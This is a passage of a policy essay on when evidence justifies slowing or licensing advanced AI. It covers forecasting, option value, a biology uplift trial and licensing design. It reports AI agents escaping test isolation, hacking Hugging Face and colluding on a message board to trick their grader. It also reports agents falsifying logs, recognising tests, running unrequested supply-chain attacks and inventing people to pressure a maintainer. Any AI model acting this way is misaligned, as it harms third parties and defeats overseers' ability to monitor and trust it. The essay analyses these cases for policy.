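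Suppose instead that past forecasts were all about 5 points too low but otherwise accurate. The regulator should then correct the forecast to 175 and add the original margin of 5, which again gives 180. If past forecasts were all 5 points too high, the same method gives 170, and the safeguards can be weaker than first planned. So errors in both directions support a wider margin, but they don't suggest that AI will keep beating expectations. A consistent record of overestimates supports a lower design level. The actual record is mixed. Typical experts' forecasts were too low on several benchmarks, and *AI 2027* was too high for 2025. This justifies less confidence in everyone's forecasts, but an upward correction to only some of them.

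However, unreliable forecasts do not justify a safety margin by themselves. If each point of shortfall in the safeguards causes a loss of *U* and each point of excess causes a loss of *O*, the design level with the lowest expected loss is the one that capability will stay below with probability *U*/(*U* + *O*). When shortfall is 19 times as harmful as excess, that probability is 95 per cent, as in the example above. When the two are equally harmful, it is 50 per cent, and the regulator should design for the median forecast with no margin, no matter how unreliable the forecast is. The safety-margin argument therefore depends on a separate reason to think that too little protection is much worse than too much. Someone who expects modest harms from AI and large benefits can accept every forecast error on record and still reject the margin. Those who accept the argument may also get their margin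 from stronger safeguards or earlier testing, without slowing development.

### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known argument against waiting for a clear sign. Its title comes from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving. He predicts that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, because people will be able to dispute every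 sign of it until it exists.

Yudkowsky supports this with cases where even the inventors misjudged how close they were. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran the first one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, there was a silence, then two tentative answers.

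A reader on MetaFilter objected that AI forecasts had erred in the opposite direction, since AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He agrees that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years ago, and argues that a forecast feels the same to the person making it whether or not it is right. But he picked Wright and Fermi because their inventions worked. To judge how often "decades away" is wrong, he would also have to count the technologies that did stay decades away, and he does not do this.

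A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The correct forecast before every roll is 20 more rolls, even when the next roll will be a 1. A forecaster can therefore be far off without having reasoned badly. Another commenter suggests that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so it might help to pick a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and train people to respond to it. That is close to a trigger, a measurable condition set in advance that brings a restriction into force.

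Yudkowsky's prediction that people would keep disagreeing about the signs has held up well. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, while Trump continued to oppose binding limits. But Yudkowsky's essay calls for starting alignment work early, which has few downsides if the danger turns out to be distant. A licensing law or a pause would have much larger downsides. The lack of a clear sign isn't enough to justify those measures, since it would also have justified them in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

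### Pace without surprise

Fast progress is a problem even when every forecast is right, because capabilities keep growing while a rule is being made. If a capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *T* months to come into force, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the meantime. For a rule that takes 18 months, time horizons grow about 6-fold if they double every 7 months, and about 23-fold if they double every 4. At METR's fastest estimate of 89 days, the factor is about 71. If models could manage two-hour tasks when legislators started work, then by the time the rule came into force models would manage tasks of about 12 hours, 45 hours or nearly six days of continuous work, depending on the doubling time.

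In June, Amodei judged that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. If capability doubles every four months, a one-year lag is an eightfold gap. If pacing stretched the doubling time to eight months, capability would grow about 5-fold over 18 months instead of 23-fold.

But these factors describe task length, and harm need not grow in proportion to it. A 23-fold increase might or might not make some attack practical. Delay also does the most damage to a law that fixes its tests in advance. A law that directs an agency to test the newest model with the best available methods goes out of date more slowly. Fast progress is therefore a strong argument for adaptable rules, but it supports slowing development only where even those rules can't keep up.

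Moving early is also difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei describes. Early on, a government can easily change course, but the technology's effects are hard to anticipate, so it doesn't know what to change. By the time it knows, companies and customers have come to depend on the technology, and it is too late to manage the effects easily. Fast progress shortens the period in between, when the government knows enough and can still act.

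### The value of waiting

Some steps are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and no later law will get them back. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land and showed that postponing an irreversible step has a value of its own if waiting brings information. Economists call this option value.

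Suppose a company would gain 10 from publishing a model's weights if the model turns out harmless and lose 60 if it turns out harmful, and the chance of harm is 10 per cent. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, which is better than never publishing. If a year of testing would settle whether the model is harmful, and the delay would cut the benefit from 10 to 8, the company could wait and publish only a harmless model. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

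If the company could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and lose only 5, releasing it at once would be worth 8.5, more than waiting would be. If the year of delay revealed nothing, the company would face the same gamble for a smaller prize, and the gamble would be worth only 1.2. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a new treatment arrives.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast society should adopt a technology as it learns about the risks. In their model, the best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity calls for slower adoption, a result they call paradoxical.

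A two-year example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A technology yields 1 in the first year and *g* in the second. It has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is, it causes a loss each year of four times that year's yield. Adopters cannot back out, but waiting a year reveals whether the technology is harmful.

- Adopting now is worth 0.9(1 + *g*) − 0.4(1 + *g*) = 0.5(1 + *g*).
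- Waiting is worth 0.9*g*.

Without growth (*g* = 1), adopting now is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.9. If productivity doubles (*g* = 2), adopting now is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 1.8. Early adopters gain an extra year of the weak version but risk being stuck with a harmful strong version, and growth increases only that risk.

The result depends on how large the loss is and whether it grows with the yield. If the loss were a fixed 4 a year whatever the yield, adopting now would be better by 0.1 at any rate of growth. If the loss only equalled the yield, productivity would have to grow more than eightfold in the year before waiting became the better choice. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper required only that the damage be proportional to the productivity gains, and the published version adds that it must be large. Their model covers the use of a technology across the economy,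 so it supports limits on use in risky sectors more directly than a pause in training. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage from misuse. The two economists suggest combining a tax with rules that confine the technology to low-risk sectors at first.

Joshua Gans, another economist, questions whether waiting teaches anything. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, he shows that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals those harms sooner. He also warns that the prospect of stricter rules can discourage innovation, citing a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible.

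Which of these arguments applies depends on the harm. Nobody can learn in a laboratory how AI will change the demand for junior accountants, and mistakes there are mostly recoverable, so it makes sense to learn from use. A laboratory can measure whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and finding that out from use would be too dangerous. Option value is therefore a good reason to test for help with pathogens before release, but a poor reason to delay release over effects on jobs.

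### How much evidence to wait for

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless measures if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for stronger evidence.

Many people would put the burden of proof on those who want new rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several of them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* before replying. California Governor Gavin Newsom cited the lack of an empirical basis as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that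 evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure. A long run without accidents can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after nine successful launches. (A craft that fails one time in ten has a 39 per cent chance of nine clean launches in a row.) They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more evidence to delay regulation. This history is a reason to distrust such demands from interested parties, but the demand can still be reasonable and should be judged on what the evidence shows. The point about disclosure is stronger, because if a company can keep quiet about a failed test, its published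 passes are much weaker evidence than the table above assumes.

Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents and admit outside assessors. Process rules produce the missing evidence. A pause and licensing are both substantive, so the paper is a strong argument for disclosure and audit, and the case for licensing depends on what those reveal. Many advocates of evidence-based policy also want more disclosure and more testing before release, so the two sides disagree more about how to describe the next step than about what it should be.

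Premise 4 is why the standard of evidence should differ between measures. A measure is worth its cost when the probability of harm exceeds *C*/*A*, where *C* is the cost and *A* is the harm it would prevent if the model is harmful. In the illustration, a reporting duty that costs $0.2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm is worthwhile above a probability of 2 per cent. A pause that costs $15 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm is worthwhile only above 30 per cent. At the starting probability of 10 per cent, only the reporting duty is worthwhile. That remains true after a beaten forecast, which raises the probability to 12 per cent, but a failed safeguard test raises it to 36 per cent and makes the pause worthwhile too.

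Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject calculations like this one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as poker players have. AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to the 10 per cent starting point, because someone who starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 0.5 per cent after the failed test and will still oppose the pause. It is a weaker objection to the likelihood ratio of a safeguard test, because researchers can run the same test on many models and compare the results with what happens later.

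Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and give compulsory licences for AI models as an example. On this view, supporters of a licence have to persuade people who do not share their general outlook on AI. They can do that by pointing to a demonstrated failure, but would struggle to do it with a forecast of catastrophe.

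### The distance between capability and effect

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will affect society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into products, particular people or firms deciding to use those products, and the products spreading through the economy. They argue that benefits and risks come mostly from use, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to the effects. On this view, when AI beats a benchmark forecast, it shows only that methods improved faster than expected.

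They give several examples of the gap. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much productivity from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam leaves out most of what lawyers do. A commercial tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. That last figure is more than two years old. If Amodei is right that models write most of the AI companies' code, those companies have adopted the technology much faster.

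The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes their claim that AI will spread slowly and five others, including that governments can set "speculative" risks aside. Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their slow-adoption argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they write that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders and how well society can absorb attacks. The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with their position, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

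Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that nobody can predict the effects of AI well, but they favour nearly the opposite policy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they want institutions to respond quickly and flexibly to unforeseen effects and to stop trying to prevent all harm. This approach, which they call resilience, includes better defences for hospitals and power grids and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In a later essay, they say that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, and that keeping powerful models out of circulation would gain a few months at most. They accept that a short delay before release could help defenders prepare.

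The disagreement depends largely on whether society could recover from the harm. After a wave of fraud, banks can repay customers and repair their systems, so resilience is a good answer. It works poorly when nobody can repair the harm, and option value then favours prevention. Not everyone who thinks AI is exceptional wants to slow it down. The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the technology, and concludes that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

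The number of steps between a capability and its effect also differs from one harm to another. If a model unexpectedly passes a law exam, clients and courts must still accept it, and professional rules must allow it, before it changes the practice of law. But a single user could exploit flaws that a model unexpectedly finds in banking software, depending on the model's safeguards and how quickly the banks repair their systems.

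## Evidence that would justify restraint

A model causes harm through a chain of events. It must be able to do something dangerous, a person must use that ability or the model must use it unasked, and the safeguards must fail to stop it. Evidence bears more directly on harm when it covers more of this chain. From the least direct to the most direct, the main kinds are:

1. a dangerous capability shown in a test
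2. measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have
3. a tendency of the model to act outside its instructions
4. the failure of a safeguard
5. a real incident

Uplift matters for deliberate misuse, while a tendency to exceed instructions matters when a model acts by itself, so a reassuring result on one doesn't reduce concern about the other. Direct evidence can also be weak. A careful trial may be more informative than an incident that nobody has properly investigated.

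### A dangerous capability in a test

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra real attack objectives against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial improvement on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but no success in the hardest class. Because the targets were real products, the result is a better guide to real attacks than a score on invented puzzles, and it shows how much help an attacker with full access to the model could get.

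It doesn't show whether an attacker would have that access, or whether defenders would use the same ability first to find and repair the flaws. The cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview raise the same question. The zero in the hardest class is also weak reassurance, as a zero on any all-or-nothing score would be.

Tests can overstate danger too. In biology, leading models have beaten experts on written benchmarks. But experts write those questions in technical language, and an expert user can recognise a bad answer and ask for a better one. A beginner in a laboratory may be unable to phrase questions that way or notice when an answer is bad. We can only measure how much the models help beginners by running an experiment with them.

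### Measured uplift: the biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

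Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks in the core sequence. With only nine successes in total, chance could easily produce a gap of that size in either direction. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it. The results were more reassuring than they forecast, and anyone who treats faster-than-forecast benchmark progress as evidence of danger should also count this result as evidence of safety.

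The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that mid-2025 models made beginners competent at this work, but it doesn't show that the models were useless either. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. A repeat with the same completion rates would need roughly 300 people in each group to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

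Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a harmful effect, no effect and a large benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. But other results also suggest a benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of that group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the control group.

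The importance of a 1.4-fold increase depends on how many people would succeed without AI. If one beginner in 1,000 could complete a dangerous project without AI, the increase would add one success for every 2,500 attempts. At the top of the interval, it would add one for about every 600. Whether either number is alarming also depends on how many people would try and how much damage one success could do, which the trial did not measure.

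The result is also out of date. Participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. These often gave wrong genetic sequences and named the wrong materials, errors that newer models may avoid. Users may also have become better at using AI since then. Participants had four hours of training in it, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. On the other hand, the trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. A real beginner would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the steps.

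The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, but the researchers registered their main comparison in advance and the funders had no authority over the design. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Until one is, a confident claim about how much today's models help beginners in a laboratory is a guess, whether alarming or reassuring.

### Acting outside instructions

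A model that people use as intended can still be dangerous if it takes actions nobody asked for. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. According to TNW, a pre-release version completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every target was simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, so the figures don't estimate how often a customer would see such an attack.

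They also mix willingness with skill, because a completed attack requires both. The results would have been the same if each model had tried in 40 per cent of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent. AISI describes the attack activity itself as more frequent, which suggests that skill does not explain the whole difference.

Another simulation gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 by Sol. Astra's violations included bypassing a safeguard on a live system and using a login it had found to read private messages. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better across a broad range of tasks but worse in a scenario that offers a tempting shortcut. A model's tendency to exceed instructions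 therefore has no single rate, and a developer who quotes only one of these tests gives a misleading picture.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which staff gave agents a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models, with live internet access and the developers' filters off. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human alertness prevented harm.

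The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, and that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. A stunt seems unlikely, because the report shows that AISI's monitoring was poor, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

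Willison's point is stronger. The set-up gave the agents the opportunity, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also exceeded their task in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is not reliable, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI can't yet say whether the agents treated the people they deceived as part of a fictional exercise. If they did, that would matter for understanding the model, but the danger to the maintainer would have been the same.

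### The failure of a safeguard

A safeguard can fail because a model or an attacker defeats it, or because nobody has switched it on. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both kinds of failure. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had cut the agents off from the internet and meant to keep them apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested this isolation and that the agents defeated it by combining previously unknown flaws.

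OpenAI had also not given the agents the instructions and automatic checks that accompany its products, and the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. In later experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell when the same kind of test used ChatGPT's normal set-up, and the largest reduction was more than 100-fold. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

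Both claims come from a company with an interest in showing that its existing tools are good enough. It made the second claim after improving its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so the next incident will be a fairer test. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at scale. If an agent would misbehave in 1 run out of 10, the reduction lowers this to 1 in 1,000, which is still 100 cases in 100,000 runs.

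People also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests.

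These failures call for different remedies. The company can switch on a missing monitor in days and write clearer rules about who must be told. The failure of isolation is more worrying, because fixing the known flaws gives little assurance that there are no others, and a stronger model will be better at finding them. A failed safeguard can also make the risk look greater than it is, since a professional tester may have time and access that few attackers have, and one broken layer does no harm if the next layer holds.

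### Real incidents

Only an incident shows that the whole chain can happen. OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login details and some private data, and copied private test material to a public page. This harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The agents later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

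OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent took part. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined. The low figure is relevant if developers can keep agents apart; otherwise, the high one is.

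People initially disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence because they could read the agents' written reasoning. They found that many agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group trick the program that graded their work. Some agents refused and left.

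Unusual conditions encouraged this behaviour. The test asked agents to attack software, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The incident shows that capable agents facing impossible tasks under weak supervision can attack a third party, and a developer may create those conditions again without noticing. It doesn't show that a model helping someone with a spreadsheet is likely to do the same.

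The investigation also had limits. The researchers, who took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their text, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note saying so.

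Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot". The incident supports her first claim. The second is a forecast, and the fact that smaller incidents are common is some evidence against it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. This count shows that the breach was not a freak event, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many times agents ran without trouble.

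### When oversight weakens

A test result is reassuring only on the assumption that the model would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. Developers report that their models can often recognise a test, which undermines that assumption. OpenAI found that agents in the July evaluation reasoned at length about how the grading program worked. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer, because they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had obtained it.

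A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. In it, a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would misbehave in real use. A dangerous model misbehaves in 80 per cent of tests that it doesn't recognise, while a safe model appears to misbehave in 5 per cent. In the last column, the dangerous model recognises three tests out of four and behaves well in all of those.

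| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous, if it never recognises the test | Chance that the model is dangerous, if it recognises three tests in four |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 2% | 9% |
| Misbehaves | 64% | 31% |

Once the model can recognise most tests, good behavior barely lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent, but misbehavior still triples it. Bad results therefore keep more of their value as evidence than good ones, and a developer can't offset a failed test with a long list of passes.

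Developers also report that some models have become harder to monitor. Overseers rely on two records, the log of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the log, and that agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the grading program, not people. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which is probably why OpenAI's monitors did so well when the company later ran them on the transcripts. If future models' reasoning becomes less readable or less honest, such monitors will work less well just when the models are more capable.

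Losing the ability to monitor a model is evidence for premise 3, that existing safeguards don't cover the added harm, because monitoring is one of those safeguards and people use it to check several others. The model may still be harmless, but the loss of monitoring justifies asking its developer for proof that doesn't depend on trusting the model's behavior in tests, such as evidence that its isolation would hold even if it tried to escape.

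### AI that speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company has also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Both findings can be true, because the share that AI leads can rise quickly for some time before progress becomes much faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

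The larger worry is that the process might feed itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort yields better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep speeding up progress even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. In the simplified form that they apply to real data, this happens when

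*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach the same capability. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's Capabilities Index is *e*. The number of index points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) is *c*, and in Epoch's data, *c* is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (*e* > 1/6.5).

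To estimate how much each point actually adds to engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI gave engineers no clear advantage, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point if the gain is spread evenly. The feedback loop was not sustaining itself over that period, since that would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

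This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. The paper also lists a newer estimate for the whole process, which is tenfold a year. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. However, research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by its coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The reported fourfold gain is also probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only about 4 per cent a point.

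Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also describe several things that could stop one, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and a limit to how far AI can improve any single algorithm. AI might also become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, while improving more slowly at others.

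The public evidence supports Amodei's claim that AI systems now help to build their successors, but it doesn't yet show that this process can sustain itself. If it ever becomes self-sustaining, there would be less time to repair safeguards, and stronger supervision of a single model would not make up for that. The most useful step for now is disclosure. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including how much computing power they used to train recent models and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents.

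### Matching the evidence to the measure

If a safeguard's fault has a known cause and outsiders can confirm that the repair works, the developer only needs to fix the safeguard. Delaying a model's release, or its first use inside the company, makes sense when the repair or the test will take longer than the time left before the planned date and the model would expose people to harm in the meantime. Slowing the whole field is much more disruptive, so it needs evidence that the problem affects several developers and that new models are arriving faster than anyone can deal with it.

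| Evidence | Does it support fixing a safeguard? | Does it support delaying one release? | Does it support slowing the whole field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in a test | Yes, if the safeguards were built for a weaker model | Yes, if nobody has tested the safeguards against this ability | Only if several developers' models have it and no known safeguard works |
| Measured uplift | Yes, if filters can block the help | Yes, if the uplift is large and people can get past the filters | Only if the uplift is large, widespread and likely to grow before defences improve |
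| Acting outside instructions | Yes, if monitoring or isolation would contain it | Yes, if it persists in the set-up that customers will use | Only if it gets worse from one generation to the next at several developers |
| Failure of a safeguard | Yes, in every case | Yes, if no other layer would stop the harm | Only if others rely on the same safeguard and nobody has a replacement |
| Real incident | Yes, once investigators know the cause | Yes, if the cause is unknown or still present | Only if the cause is common to the industry and repairs can't keep up |
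| Loss of oversight | Yes, if a different check can replace the lost one | Yes, if the case for safety rests on tests the model can recognise | Only if it follows from training methods that most developers use |
| AI-driven acceleration | Yes, if people can no longer review the work that AI does | Rarely, because the research takes place before release | Yes, if outside measurements show a lasting rise in pace that safety work can't match |

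## Licensing: what a scheme contains and whether it would work

Under a licensing law, an authority reviews evidence such as failed tests and incident reports before a developer goes ahead, and it can refuse permission. Such evidence does not stop a developer by itself. The law's drafters must decide who needs permission and for what, what standard applicants must meet, who tests them, who rules on applications, and how a company can appeal a decision or lose its licence. Bills that sound alike differ on most of these points.

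### The parts of a licence

A law can apply to particular AI models, to particular uses of them, or to the companies that build them. Most proposals start with the model and measure its size by the computing power used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The FRONTIER Act sets it at 10²⁶ and also counts later fine-tuning, according to the text posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Such thresholds become outdated quickly. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in just over two years a developer can match a 10²⁶ model with a tenth of the computing power, and the new model falls below the 10²⁶ threshold.

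Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead, as American law regulates banks and insurers. They point out that AI systems now combine several models with other software, so the danger depends on more than the size of one model. Anthropic's framework uses both tests, covering companies that train models above its threshold and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would be exempt.

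A licence can cover the company, a training run, use inside the company, or release. To license a company, the authority checks its competence and conduct, but this reveals little about the company's next model. A training licence comes before anyone can test the new model, so the authority can judge only the plan, the security arrangements and the developer's earlier models. A release licence allows the fullest tests but comes too late to prevent harm that a model does before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

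The standard is the hardest part of a licensing scheme to write. American aviation rules require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. AI bills specify how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not how likely it must be before the government should act. According to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

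Showing that the probability is low would also take a lot of testing. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a serious violation, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million runs without a serious violation, and the result would apply only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

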